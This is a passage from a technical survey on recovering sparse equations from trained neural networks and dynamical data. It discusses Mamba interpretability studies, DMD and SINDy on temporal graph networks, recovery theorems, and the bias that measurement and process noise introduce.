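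In *Sparse Mamba*, Hamdan, Pan and Cetin (2024) fix the form of the equations in advance by training the original Mamba with A in controllable canonical form, in which n numbers determine the whole n-by-n matrix. They report a 5% improvement in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and 3% less training time. For a layer with fixed coefficients, one input and no redundant states, this form is unique, so two such layers with the same behaviour would have the same numbers. However, a small change in those numbers can greatly change the layer's behaviour. For example, the polynomial λ² − 1.8λ + 0.81 describes two memories that both shrink to 0.9 of their size at each step. Changing 0.81 to 0.80 makes the factors 0.8 and 1.0, so the second memory never fades.

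### What interpretability studies have found in Mamba

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a compact equation for the hidden state of a large selective model. Interpretability studies of Mamba have instead looked for parts of the state that matter for certain outputs, or for features that match a human concept.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters. They looked for components of the hidden activity that vary strongly with Δ and whose removal harms next-word prediction. Multiplying the selected components by 5 or 2 while the model ran improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. This is causal evidence that the components affect performance, but the selection kept 668 of 768 components, which is hard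 to reconcile with the claim that a small number of them dominate.

They also disturbed components linked to factual knowledge. The paper reports that this raised Mamba's perplexity by 394.1%, but that figure is for only one of nine kinds of fact. Across all nine, the increases ranged from 46% for continents to 475% for capitals, while the changes in a similar-sized transformer ranged from −45% to +22%. These results show where Mamba is fragile but don't identify the rule its state follows.

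In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) show how easily such findings can be false. They trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily stock-market prices and economic data. They then looked for rising, falling and sideways markets using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a long list. An earlier version of the study identified these regimes with an F1 score of 1.00, the best possible value (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms).

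The regime labels came from three of the network's own inputs, and training included a separate task of predicting those labels. When Roy and colleagues removed both leaks, the score fell to 0.398. A simple regression on the raw inputs reached 0.435, and features from an untrained Mamba with random weights reached 0.364. With only one leak present, the score stayed at about 0.40 or below, so the perfect result required both. A small set of features still correlated with outside measures of financial stress that the network never received.

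The untrained network is also a useful control for equation extraction. Even with random weights, a recurrent network's hidden state retains information about recent inputs, so an equation may fit it well for reasons unrelated to learning.

Chaotic systems could provide a cleaner test for Mamba because their true equations are known. In *PhyxMamba*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba-based models to continue short recordings of such systems, and they report prediction accuracy more than 44% better than the strongest competitor's on Lorenz-96. They aimed to build a good simulator rather than find an equation, but someone could now try to recover the Lorenz-96 equations from one of these models and check each term.

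### Linear models of nonlinear networks

Linear equations can also describe some networks whose update rules are nonlinear, if one adds suitable functions of the state as variables, as Koopman models such as Koopman-SHRED do. Consider

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t),  y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + x(t)².

The x² term makes the system nonlinear. Adding w = x² as a third variable gives w(t+1) = 0.81w(t) and y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + w(t), so three linear equations describe the system exactly.

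For some systems, no finite number of added variables gives an exact linear model. The one-bit unit from the first SINDy example settles at 1 or −1 depending on which side of zero it starts. In a finite linear model that settles, the final state depends continuously on the starting state, so it cannot jump like this. A linear model built on a finite set of continuous functions that includes h therefore cannot reproduce the unit exactly. The same problem arises for any network that stores a decision in one of several separate resting states, although a linear model may still describe the network well near each one.

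Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the usual way to fit such a model. The analyst records hidden states, often compresses them with principal component analysis, and uses least squares to find the matrix K that best satisfies h(t+1) ≈ K h(t). Each eigenvector of K, called a mode, has its own frequency and rate of growth or decay.

These rates can be misleading when the network receives inputs. Suppose a unit follows h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t), so it forgets half its state at every step. Under a constant input of 1, it settles at 2, and DMD fitted to the settled states returns a factor of 1, as if the unit had perfect memory. Adding u as an extra column would not separate the effects of the state and the input, because both are constant. Separating them requires recordings in which the input varies.

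### Tests on temporal graph networks

*Interpreting Temporal Graph Neural Networks with Koopman Theory* (Guerra, Scardapane and Bianchi, 2026) applies both DMD and SINDy to networks trained on temporal graphs. These graphs consist of nodes and the changing connections between them, such as people and their contacts. Two of the three architectures are recurrent, and the third uses convolutions over time.

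In the main task, each node is either infected or not, and the network has to distinguish a spreading process simulated on recorded social contacts from a version with the infected nodes shuffled at every step. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 99% across five datasets. Because Guerra and colleagues simulated the infections, they knew when each one happened, which nodes it reached and which contact passed it on.

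They used DMD to look for infection times and important nodes. They chose modes whose eigenvalues have magnitude close to 1, which barely grow or fade, and took a rapid change in such a mode as a sign of an infection. They counted a node as important if its value in the mode ended far from the average. To look for contacts, they fitted SINDy with products of neighbouring nodes' hidden states, up to third degree, and for each pair of nodes summed the absolute values of the coefficients of all terms involving that pair.

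They compared the DMD results with saliency, a standard method that measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. For infection times, DMD had the higher F1 score in 8 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, and saliency in the other 7. DMD's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.59, so it often missed infections or raised false alarms.

DMD seems to do better than saliency at finding infected nodes. It had the higher AUC in 11 of the 15 cases and tied in one. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks an infected node above an uninfected one, and guessing gives 0.5. But several of the saliency scores are far below 0.5, so saliency ranked those nodes well but in reverse order. For the convolutional network, saliency scored 0.15, 0.37, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.22. Reversing the ranking would give 0.85, 0.63, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.78, which beats DMD on three of the five datasets,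 so much of DMD's advantage may come from the direction of saliency's ranking.

SINDy's AUC for identifying the contacts that passed on an infection ranged from 0.59 to 0.92. The results include no other method for comparison on this task. A natural baseline would rank pairs by how often they were in contact, since frequent contact makes infection more likely.

The main results also lack a comparison with an untrained network. This matters a lot because infection status is the network's input, so a node's hidden state will probably change when the node becomes infected even if the weights are random. Guerra and colleagues observe that the sum of the DMD node weights follows the number of infected nodes and infer that the network learned to count them, but an untrained network might produce the same pattern.

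These tests measure whether the explanations match the infections, not whether the SINDy model reproduces the network's behavior, which it probably does not do well. As printed, the model uses the same coefficients for every coordinate of a node's hidden state, and the lowest-order terms in its library are squares and products, so it could not express a state that keeps its value between steps. The coefficients may still be useful as importance scores, but they are not a readable version of the update rule.

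### A nonlinear model with physical coordinates

Liu, Bacsa and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Neural ODEs for Interpretable Learning and Symbolic Discovery*, keep the dynamics nonlinear and decide in advance what the hidden state means. Their "structured state-space model" is the engineer's description of a vibrating object, not an S4 layer. The state consists of a displacement x and a velocity v, and the sensor measures acceleration:

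ẋ = v,  v̇ = f(x, v, u),  sensor reading = f(x, v, u).

A single function f therefore determines both the motion and the measurement, and it is the only thing the network has to learn.

They represent f with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which each connection has its own adjustable curve instead of a weight followed by a fixed function such as tanh. Training penalises both the size of the curves and the number in use. After training, the software matches each remaining curve to a simple formula, such as x³. The resulting equation then goes back into the model, and further training adjusts its constants.

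This structure removes most of the freedom in the hidden coordinates. Doubling x would double the predicted acceleration, so the sensor's units fix the scale. Acceleration alone does not fix the zero point, however. If the true law is v̇ = −x³ and the network measures displacement as z = x − 1, the law becomes

v̇ = −1 − 3z − 3z² − z³.

One term has become four, but both versions predict the same readings. We could tell which version is right if we knew the object's resting position or its starting point.

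Liu and colleagues recovered the cubic stiffness of the Duffing oscillator and the nonlinear damping of the Van der Pol oscillator from simulated acceleration data. They also obtained a symbolic model from vibration tests on an F-16 aircraft, and report that it predicted better than two classical methods and neural differential equations without this structure. Unlike the two oscillators, the aircraft has no known equation to check each term against.

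## When the recovered equation is provably the right one

For most trained networks, as for the F-16 aircraft, no known equation exists to check an extracted model against. A theorem could help by stating conditions under which the fitted terms must be the true ones. Such theorems exist for sparse regression, but nearly all concern raw data from systems whose state variables are already known. Applying them to a trained network also requires accounting for the network's own errors.

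### From network error to coefficient error

Suppose the true rate of change of one state variable is a combination of library terms with coefficients ξ*. An analyst reads the rates from a trained network at m states, and the vector e holds the network's errors at those states. The regression target is then

b = Θξ* + e.

If no library column is a combination of the others, least squares has the unique solution (ΘᵀΘ)⁻¹Θᵀb. Substituting for b gives

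ξ̂ − ξ* = (ΘᵀΘ)⁻¹Θᵀe.

The matrix in front of e lengthens a vector by a factor of at most 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of Θ. Therefore

‖ξ̂ − ξ*‖ ≤ ‖e‖ / σ_min.

σ_min is small when some combination of library terms nearly cancels at every recorded state. The regression can then add a large multiple of that combination while barely changing the fit.

For the one-bit unit in the first SINDy example, the six errors have a norm of 0.0079 and σ_min is 0.585. The bound is 0.0134, and the actual error of the first fit was 0.0113.

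The same bound shows when thresholding keeps exactly the right terms. Write E for ‖e‖/σ_min and ξ_min for the size of the smallest true coefficient. After the first fit, every false term has a coefficient no larger than E, and every true term has one of at least ξ_min − E. Any cutoff λ with

E < λ < ξ_min − E

therefore deletes all the false terms and none of the true ones. Refitting cannot spoil the result, because removing columns never lowers σ_min, so the remaining coefficients stay within E of their true values. A suitable cutoff exists only if E is less than half of ξ_min. For the one-bit unit, the guaranteed range is 0.0134 to 0.0866, which includes the cutoff of 0.02 used earlier. Cutoffs from 0.006 to 0.10 all work on these six points, since the bound allows for the worst possible pattern of errors.

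Recording more hidden states doesn't necessarily reduce E. Both ‖e‖ and σ_min grow roughly as √m, so their ratio approaches the typical network error divided by √λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of ΘᵀΘ/m. A network makes the same error every time it is in the same state, so its errors don't average out as independent errors mostly would, which would make the coefficient error fall as 1/√m. If the network has learned 0.12h − 0.1h³ where the truth is 0.1h − 0.1h³, a fit to a million hidden states will still give 0.12 as the coefficient of h.

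A missing library term also counts as part of e and can make the bound too large to be useful. The bound assumes that the recorded states contain no errors, since errors there would change Θ itself. Hidden states copied from memory meet this assumption.

Finite-sample theorems for more complicated systems have a similar structure. For systems in which past states affect the present, *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems* (2026) proves that if an error bound is smaller than a margin, the estimator finds exactly the right terms with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chosen failure probability.

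### What the solvers guarantee

Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *On the Convergence of the SINDy Algorithm*, proved that thresholded least squares always stops. They assume only that no library column is a combination of the others. Each round can delete terms but never restore them, so a library of p terms needs at most p rounds. If the library matrix is scaled so that its largest singular value is 1, every round that changes the solution also lowers

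‖Θξ − b‖² + λ²‖ξ‖₀,

where ‖ξ‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients. The procedure ends at a local minimum of this quantity.

A local minimum is a weak guarantee here, because the least-squares fit to any subset of the library is one, and a library of 20 terms has about a million subsets. Changing the fitted coefficients slightly worsens the fit, and adding a term with a tiny coefficient increases the penalty by λ² but barely improves the fit. The solver also converges with the cutoff of 0.12 that deleted all four terms of the one-bit unit, but to an equation in which nothing ever changes. Convergence is evidence for the right equation only when combined with a condition on the errors, such as the one above. Zhang and Schaeffer also give conditions under which the procedure finds the solution in one step.

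Weak-form SINDy (WSINDy) has a guarantee for noisy measurements. It avoids estimating rates of change by multiplying the equation by a smooth test function ψ(t) that is zero at both ends of a time window. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from the data to ψ:

−∫ψ′(t) x(t) dt = Σⱼ ξⱼ ∫ψ(t) θⱼ(x(t)) dt.

The integrals average out much of the noise. In *Asymptotic consistency of the WSINDy algorithm in the limit of continuum data*, Messenger and Bortz (2022) show that if the noise is below a critical level, the probability that WSINDy selects exactly the right terms approaches one as samples become denser within a fixed time window (or region of space and time). They assume that measurement errors are independent and that the library contains the true model. For a large class of models, including the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the result holds at any noise level.

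Other models do have a critical noise level, because averaging a nonlinear term over noise leaves a bias. Suppose the true equation is dx/dt = −x³ and the recorded value is x + ε, where ε is symmetric noise with variance σ². The average of (x + ε)³ is x³ + 3σ²x. With dense samples, the regression offsets the extra 3σ²x by adding a false term of that size to the equation. A cutoff of 0.1 removes this term only while σ is below about 0.18. Messenger and Bortz prove that smoothing the data first, for instance with a moving average, removes the critical level for any model with locally Lipschitz nonlinearities, which include all polynomials. Process noise needs separate consistency results.

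Messenger and Bortz point out that earlier recovery theorems for chaotic and structured systems require the rate of change at each point. Their own guarantees avoid this requirement, but it is mostly not a problem for post-hoc extraction, because a trained network can supply the rate. Messenger and Bortz also criticise a guarantee for the lasso because it requires the library columns to be sufficiently dissimilar, and in equation discovery the columns often aren't. That objection does apply to hidden states, whose coordinates are often strongly correlated.

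*Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos* (Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested several solvers on simulated data from 70 chaotic systems. Thresholded least squares, the old solver, performed strongly, as did a newer method that searches over sets of terms directly. The weak form clearly improved the results even without noise, probably because the standard version estimated rates by simple finite differences. The benchmark didn't test what happens when the library lacks a needed term, because all 70 systems had polynomial equations of at most fourth degree and the library included polynomials up to that degree.

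### The SINDy-SHRED theorems

SINDy-SHRED, the joint-training method used for the sea-surface model, comes with two theorems that bound the error of long forecasts. Gao and colleagues use them to argue that a sparse equation has a theoretical advantage over a deep network. For the sparse equation, the expected error after time T is at most of order

e^(LT) · s · √(p/n),

where p is the number of library terms, n the number of samples and s the standard deviation of the errors in the estimated rates. L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the rates can change from one state to another.

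The proof starts from the same formula for ξ̂ − ξ*. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the expected squared coefficient error is s² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of ΘᵀΘ. Gao and colleagues assume that every eigenvalue is at least cn for some constant c, so the sum is at most p/(cn). They then use Grönwall's inequality, a standard result on accumulating errors, to bound the forecast error in terms of the coefficient error. As printed, this step evaluates the true and fitted equations at the same state, but a forecast applies the fitted equation to its own predicted state. The usual argument corrects this and also gives a bound that grows exponentially with time.

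The theorem has several assumptions:

- The library contains the true equation.
- The hidden coordinates are given.
- The forecast starts from exactly the right state.
- A forecast that leaves the region of the training data is moved back into it.

Joint training produces none of these. It is also designed to reduce the differences between the hidden states and the equation's predictions, so those differences are unlikely to behave like independent noise. Their small size doesn't show that the equation describes the physical system. The theorem also concerns ordinary least squares, so it doesn't prove that pruning keeps the right terms.

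For a deep network with k layers, the second theorem gives a bound of order

(log n)⁴ · B^(k(H+1)) · √(k/n) + log(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the number of forecast steps, and B limits the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This bound is usually far larger than the one for the sparse equation. But both are upper limits, and a larger upper limit doesn't imply a larger error.

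Errors never grow in a network with three layers of 64 ReLU units that copies a nonnegative state unchanged. Each weight matrix is the identity, which has a Frobenius norm of 8, so after 100 steps the factor B^(k(H+1)) is 8³⁰³, or about 10²⁷³. The spectral norm, which measures the most a matrix can stretch a vector, is 1 for the identity and would give a factor of 1.

The sparse bound can be just as uninformative. In the sea-surface equations, L is about 7.7 per year and the test period is 318 weeks (6.1 years), so the factor e^(LT) is more than 10²⁰. Over the same period, the growing component gains about 10% and the yearly cycle loses about 5%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential factor is pessimistic and suggest, without proof, that the error grows more like LT in practice.

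Much of the gap between the theorems comes from how they bound the growth of differences over time. The sparse bound uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole equation, while the network bound multiplies a separate limit for each layer and step. If a network's one-step rule amplifies differences by at most e^(LΔt), then over H = T/Δt steps it amplifies them by at most e^(LT), as in the sparse bound. A sparse equation may need less data because it has fewer coefficients, but this advantage depends on having the right library. The network proof also relies on an assumption, that training has made the error on the training data negligible.

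Gao and colleagues also compare actual errors in a small experiment on the pendulum equation ẍ = −sin x. A GRU network with three layers of 500 units extrapolated poorly, while SINDy did well. The test favours SINDy if its library contains sin x, because the correct term is then already among the candidates.

### Trajectories that cannot identify the equation

The constant c in the sparse theorem hides another requirement, which is that the recorded states must distinguish the library terms. Take a point that moves around the unit circle according to

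dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x.

Everywhere on the circle, x² + y² = 1. The columns for 1, x² and y² are therefore linearly dependent, and σ_min is zero. The same data also fit

dx/dt = −y + x(1 − x² − y²),  dy/dt = x + y(1 − x² − y²),

because the added terms vanish on the circle. The two systems respond differently to a disturbance. If something pushes the point out to radius 2, it keeps circling at radius 2 in the first system but returns to the unit circle in the second.

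Sparsity doesn't show which system produced the data, because SINDy would normally select the shorter equations even if the data came from the second system after it had settled. Small variations in the radius help only slightly. If the radius alternates between 0.99 and 1.01, the term x(1 − x² − y²) has a typical size of 0.014, about 2% of the typical size of dx/dt. A network error of that size and pattern could add or remove the whole term.

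In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) use this example to show how additional states can help. Polynomials up to third degree in two variables give ten library columns, but only seven are independent on the circle. They replaced half of the 600 noise-free samples with samples from trajectories still approaching the circle. The library then had full rank, and both SINDy and PySR recovered the equations exactly.

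Their main experiment varies the trajectories while keeping the form of the equations fixed. They simulated Lorenz-84, a three-variable model of the atmosphere, and changed only its forcing parameter. Depending on the forcing, the system rests at a fixed point, follows a small or large cycle, or moves chaotically. They scored the recovered equations from 0 to 1 for having the right terms with accurate coefficients. In the table, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of ΘᵀΘ/m, and the scores are for noise-free data.

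| Motion | λ_min | SINDy, large library | PySR, extra terms allowed | SINDy, true terms only | PySR, true terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Small cycle | 0.00006 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Large cycle and five chaotic cases | 0.0016–0.005 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |

No amount of data from a fixed point can identify the equation. Gallo and colleagues prove that for every candidate equation, a different one fits equally well and has no more terms. For example, while the one-bit unit rests at h = 1, its change per step is zero, and so are h − h², h − h³ and 1 − h, so each fits the data equally well. Hidden states recorded only after a memory-storing network has settled therefore contain no information about how it reached the memory or what would make it leave.

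The large cycle was as informative as the chaotic trajectories, so chaos was unnecessary. In earlier theory, discovery required chaos because the unknown rates could be any continuous function of the state, and a trajectory therefore had to visit the whole region of interest. With a fixed library, the trajectory only has to vary enough to separate the library's terms. Kaptanoglu and colleagues likewise found no significant relation between the amount of chaos and SINDy's performance, although they compared different systems.

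The score of 0.64 for the small cycle is partly due to the solver. The data had no noise, the rates were exact and λ_min was above zero, so ordinary least squares would have found the exact coefficients, apart from rounding errors. Gallo and colleagues' solver adds a ridge penalty of 0.05, which discourages large coefficients. With 5,000 samples, the penalty shrinks the part of the solution along the weakest direction by about 14%. This can distort the coefficients enough for thresholding to keep a false term or delete a true one.

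The small cycle would still cause problems for equations extracted from a network. By the first bound, a typical network error of 0.001 could change the coefficients by as much as 0.13 on the small cycle, but by at most 0.025 on the other trajectories that move. The smallest coefficient in the Lorenz-84 equations is 0.25, so exact selection is guaranteed only if the coefficient error stays below 0.125. Gallo and colleagues used simulated data, not a trained network, but one can calculate λ_min from recorded hidden states before fitting anything. Its value depends on the scale of the variables, and they haven't tested whether it predicts success on its own.

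Accurate predictions don't rule out this kind of failure. When Gallo and colleagues removed every true term from the library, SINDy still achieved an R² of 1.00 on unseen data for two of the five small-cycle trajectories. Kaptanoglu and colleagues warn that coefficients can be wrong even when the prediction error is extremely small. The wrong equation can also describe different physics. For example, gravity and a linear spring can produce the same circular orbit.

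An analyst can set a network's hidden state to any value and calculate the next state, which is often impossible in a physical experiment. This provides as many off-trajectory samples as needed. These samples can identify the network's own rule, but not the law behind the data. For example, if the training data covered only the unit circle, the network's behaviour at radius 2 is an extrapolation that no observation has tested.

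### Identifying the coordinates as well

All these results assume that the state variables are known. *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (Trenta, Massidda and colleagues, 2026) considers the harder case where the data are images and both the variables and the equations are unknown. It shows that sparse equations alone don't guarantee that each learned variable corresponds to a true one. Separating the variables correctly isn't enough either, because each learned variable may still be a distorted version of the true one, with a longer equation.

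Their method, SPEED-AE, combines the two requirements. It starts with a network that has learned to separate the variables, using information such as recorded interventions. A small autoencoder then transforms each variable separately, and the training favours transformations that make the equations sparse.

Suppose the true and learned equations are polynomials, and each true variable is an invertible polynomial function of one learned variable. A lemma shows that if the learned equations are as sparse as possible, under a measure of sparsity that ignores factors depending only on the variable itself, then each true variable z is related to its learned version w by z = a·wᵖ. Sparsity therefore rules out most distortions, but the power p can remain unknown.

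Their predator–prey example shows why. The true equations are

dz₁/dt = 0.66z₁ − 1.33z₁z₂,  dz₂/dt = −z₂ + z₁z₂.

Replacing z₁ with w³ gives

dw/dt = 0.22w − 0.443wz₂,  dz₂/dt = −z₂ + w³z₂.

Both versions have four terms, so counting terms cannot determine whether the variable is the number of prey or its cube root.

The lemma also assumes that no terms cancel when the variables change. Trenta and colleagues expect cancellations to be rare, but their own example has a natural one. The populations are in balance at z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.496. Measuring both from that point, with u = z₁ − 1 and v = z₂ − 0.496, gives

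du/dt = −1.33v − 1.33uv,  dv/dt = 0.496u + uv.

This is another set of four terms, related to the original by a shift that z = a·wᵖ doesn't allow. The lemma still holds because its assumption excludes this case. But analysts often centre hidden states on a fixed point, which is the kind of shift that makes constants cancel.

Trenta and colleagues report that, in experiments on predator–prey, Lorenz and two-pendulum systems, SPEED-AE recovered equations closer to the true ones than the methods they compared it with. The final version transforms the variables with general neural networks, because polynomial transformations were too inflexible to train well. The lemma therefore doesn't cover this version, and the evidence that it works is empirical.

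### The links that theorems cover

Extracting an equation from a trained network involves several steps, and a proof for one step doesn't extend to the others. *Support-Safe Variational Hybrid Filtering for Contact-Mode and Sparse-Law Recovery* (2026) uses a learned filter to estimate the states of a mechanical system and then fits a sparse law. It proves bounds on the coefficient error and exact selection of terms after thresholding, but the deterministic results are explicitly conditional on the library matrix the filter produced. If the filter's estimates are poor, the conditions may fail.

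| Link | What a theorem can guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known states and rates to equation | Small coefficient errors and the right terms | Correct library, informative states, small errors |
| Noisy measurements to equation | The right terms as samples become denser | Correct library, known variables, noise below any critical level |
| Learned variables to true variables | Agreement up to a power and a scale factor | Variables already separated, polynomial equations and transformations, no cancellations |
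| Training data to a recurrent network's rule | None of these theorems applies | – |
| Joint training to the true coordinates and equation | None of these theorems applies | – |

The missing guarantee for the network's rule is the most serious gap, because the first bound needs a value for e, the error in the hidden state's rate of change. A low training loss shows that the network's outputs are accurate on the training data, but it doesn't limit e. The rate of change also has no true value to compare with until somebody fixes the coordinates, so researchers can measure e only in simulations with known equations.

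It is easier to prove that an extracted equation matches the network than that it matches the system that produced the data, because both the equation and the network can be computed at any chosen state. They can be compared on a grid of states spaced so that every state of interest lies within a distance ρ of a grid point. If the difference between their outputs changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the difference at any state of interest is at most Kρ more than the largest difference on the grid. With three hidden variables and 100 values of each, the grid has a million points, which a computer can check quickly. With 100 hidden variables, even two values of each would give about 10³⁰ points, too many to check.

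## Measurement noise and Gaussian randomness

An extracted equation can match a network perfectly and still repeat an error caused by noisy training data. Sensor errors bias the rule that a network or a regression learns. The system itself may also move partly at random, in which case no deterministic equation can describe it completely. The two problems need different remedies, and some remedies for sensor errors give wrong answers when the dynamics are random. Most of the methods below work on raw data.

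### Bias from noisy readings

Take the rule x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), and suppose an observer starts the system from many different states, centred on zero, and records each state and its successor. Each reading is w(t) = x(t) + ε(t), with errors that are independent of the states and of each other. Least squares predicts w(t+1) from w(t) with the slope

Cov(w(t+1), w(t)) / Var(w(t)) = 0.9 S / (S + N),

where S is the variance of the states and N the variance of the errors. The errors cancel out of the covariance but add N to the denominator. If S is four times N, the slope is 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72. Statisticians call this errors-in-variables bias. More data only makes the estimate settle more firmly on 0.72. The mistake is large in practical terms, since the true state takes about 6.6 steps to halve and the fitted one only 2.1.

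A network that sees only the present reading and minimises squared error learns the same 0.72 if the states and errors are Gaussian.

An analyst who knows N can simply divide the slope by S/(S + N), which is 0.8 here. Otherwise, an earlier reading can help. Errors at different times are independent, so

Cov(w(t+1), w(t−1)) / Cov(w(t), w(t−1)) = 0.9.

The bias gets worse when the regression predicts a rate of change. The usual estimate, (w(t+Δ) − w(t))/Δ, has an error with standard deviation √(2N)/Δ, so readings taken ten times as often give rates that are ten times as noisy. The error ε(t) also enters both the rate and the library column for x, with opposite signs. A reading that is too high therefore seems to be followed by a fall, which adds false decay to the fitted model. The table shows the result for a system that decays at 0.1 per unit of time, again with S = 4N.

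| Time between readings | True factor per step | Fitted factor per step | Fitted rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.28 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.792 | −2.08 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.7992 | −20.08 | −0.1 |

A central difference, (w(t+Δ) − w(t−Δ))/(2Δ), does not use w(t), so it avoids the shared error. The 20% shrinkage remains.

### Averaging, ensembles and explicit noise estimates

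Weak-form SINDy reduces both problems because its integrals average over a time window. If a window effectively averages 100 readings while the state barely changes, the noise variance falls from 1/4 to 1/400 of the signal variance, and the shrinkage falls from 20% to 0.25%. However, the integrals need enough readings. Fung, Fasel and Juniper (2024) warn in *Rapid Bayesian Identification of Sparse Nonlinear Dynamics from Scarce and Noisy Data* that the weak form can introduce its own bias when the sampling rate is low.

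Ensemble methods fit SINDy to many random subsets of the data and compare or combine the results. This shows which terms depend on a few readings and gives a range for each coefficient. Ensembles cannot remove errors-in-variables bias. Every subset of the data above would give a slope near 0.72, and a reader could mistake the narrow range for accuracy. Ensembles also take about ten times as much computation as a single thresholded fit, according to Fung and colleagues.

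Their own method, Bayesian-SINDy, estimates how the error in each reading affects the library's columns. With a reading error of 0.1, the column for x² has an error of about 0.4 at x = 2 but only 0.1 at x = 0.5, so the method gives the second point more weight. It then chooses terms by the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all plausible coefficients. A superfluous term lowers the evidence, but a small, real coefficient can be kept, which is difficult with thresholding. Fung and colleagues report that the method performs better than thresholded least squares on scarce, noisy data, including historical records of lynx and hare populations.

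To speed up computation, they treat the errors in different library terms and in the rate of change as independent. They call this approximation ad hoc and support it with examples. It would work poorly for forward differences, where the error shared by the library terms and the rate causes most of the bias. They also point out that some earlier tests added noise to the rates but left the states exact, which makes the problem too easy.

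Ding (2026), in *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, instead estimates the error in each reading while training a feedforward network to give the state's rate of change. The method subtracts the estimated error from a reading, uses the network to predict the state several steps forwards and backwards in time, adds the estimated errors for those times, and compares the results with the recorded values. A penalty on the size of the estimated errors keeps the method from attributing everything in the data to error. The cleaned data then go into a SINDy autoencoder.

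The test used one Lorenz trajectory with 1,500 readings per time unit. At that sampling rate, a reading error of 0.5 would cause an error of about 1,060 per time unit in derivatives estimated by differencing, far above the true derivatives, so denoising is essential. The table gives the relative errors.

| Measurement noise | Reconstructed state | Rates of the reconstructed state | Rates of the latent state |
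|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| 15% | 2.4% | 15.8% | 8.4% |

The printed equations are

ż₁ = −9.97z₁ + 10.05z₂
ż₂ = 27.51z₁ − 0.78z₂ − 5.32z₁z₃
ż₃ = −2.71z₃ + 5.53z₁z₂.

Multiplying all three variables by 5.4 turns the coefficients of the two products into −0.99 and 1.02, where the Lorenz equations have −1 and 1. Every coefficient is then within about 2.5% of its true value except −0.78, which should be −1. (The paper uses a more complicated change of variables, which does not produce the transformed equations it prints.) The recovery is good, but Ding tested only the Lorenz system. Ding also did not run the autoencoder without the noise estimates, so it is unclear how much the estimates helped.

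The method also assumes that the clean state follows a deterministic rule. If random disturbances affect the state itself (process noise), the method can only treat them as sensor errors and subtract them. Ding leaves process noise to future work.

### Regressions for drift and diffusion

With Gaussian process noise, the usual model is a stochastic differential equation,

dx = b(x) dt + σ(x) dW.

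The drift b is the average rate of change, σ sets the strength of the random motion, and W is Brownian motion, whose increments over separate intervals are independent and Gaussian. Over a short step Δ,

x(t+Δ) − x(t) ≈ b(x)Δ + σ(x)√Δ ξ,

where ξ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over many steps that start from the same x removes the random term, so the mean increment divided by Δ is b(x). Squaring the increment before averaging gives b²Δ² + σ²Δ, so the mean squared increment divided by Δ is σ² + b²Δ, which approaches σ² as Δ shrinks.

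SINDy therefore needs two regressions on the function library. Fitting the increments divided by Δ gives the drift, and fitting the squared increments divided by Δ gives σ². With several variables, the products of their increments show whether their random motions are correlated.

A single increment contains almost no information about the drift. For σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the increment divided by Δ has a random error of 10. Faster sampling gives more increments but makes each one noisier, and for a constant drift these effects cancel exactly. The average of all the increments divided by Δ is

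(x(T) − x(0))/T = b + σW(T)/T,

which depends only on the first and last readings. W(T) has standard deviation √T, so the standard error is σ/√T. With σ = 1 and T = 100 it is 0.1, however fast one samples. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a record of 10,000 time units.

Diffusion behaves differently because every squared increment gives new information about σ². The relative standard error of the σ² estimate is √(2Δ/T), or 1.4% for Δ = 0.01 and T = 100. Sampling ten times as often reduces it to 0.45%.

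Sensor errors can ruin the diffusion estimate when sampling is fast. Errors with variance N add 2N/Δ to the mean squared increment divided by Δ. If their standard deviation is 0.01, they add 0.02 when Δ = 0.01 but 2 when Δ = 0.0001, which would triple the estimate for σ² = 1. Sensor errors can be detected by averaging the products of neighbouring increments. This average is near zero for pure process noise, but sensor errors make it −N because a reading that is too high raises one increment and lowers the next.

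### Consistency and sparsity

*Sparse learning of stochastic dynamic equations* (Boninsegna, Nüske and Clementi, 2017) proved that both regressions are consistent. As the record grows longer and the time step shorter, the coefficients converge to those that approximate the drift and diffusion with the smallest average squared error the library allows, with each state weighted by how often the system visits it. The approximation may therefore be poor where the system rarely goes, such as the top of a barrier between two resting states.

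The theorem also applies when the analyst tracks only a few of a system's variables, for example when describing 100 hidden units with three equations. The regression then gives an effective drift and diffusion, averaged over the untracked variables. This is a meaningful model only if the untracked variables change much faster than the tracked ones. Boninsegna and colleagues assume this separation of timescales, but a trained network may not have it.

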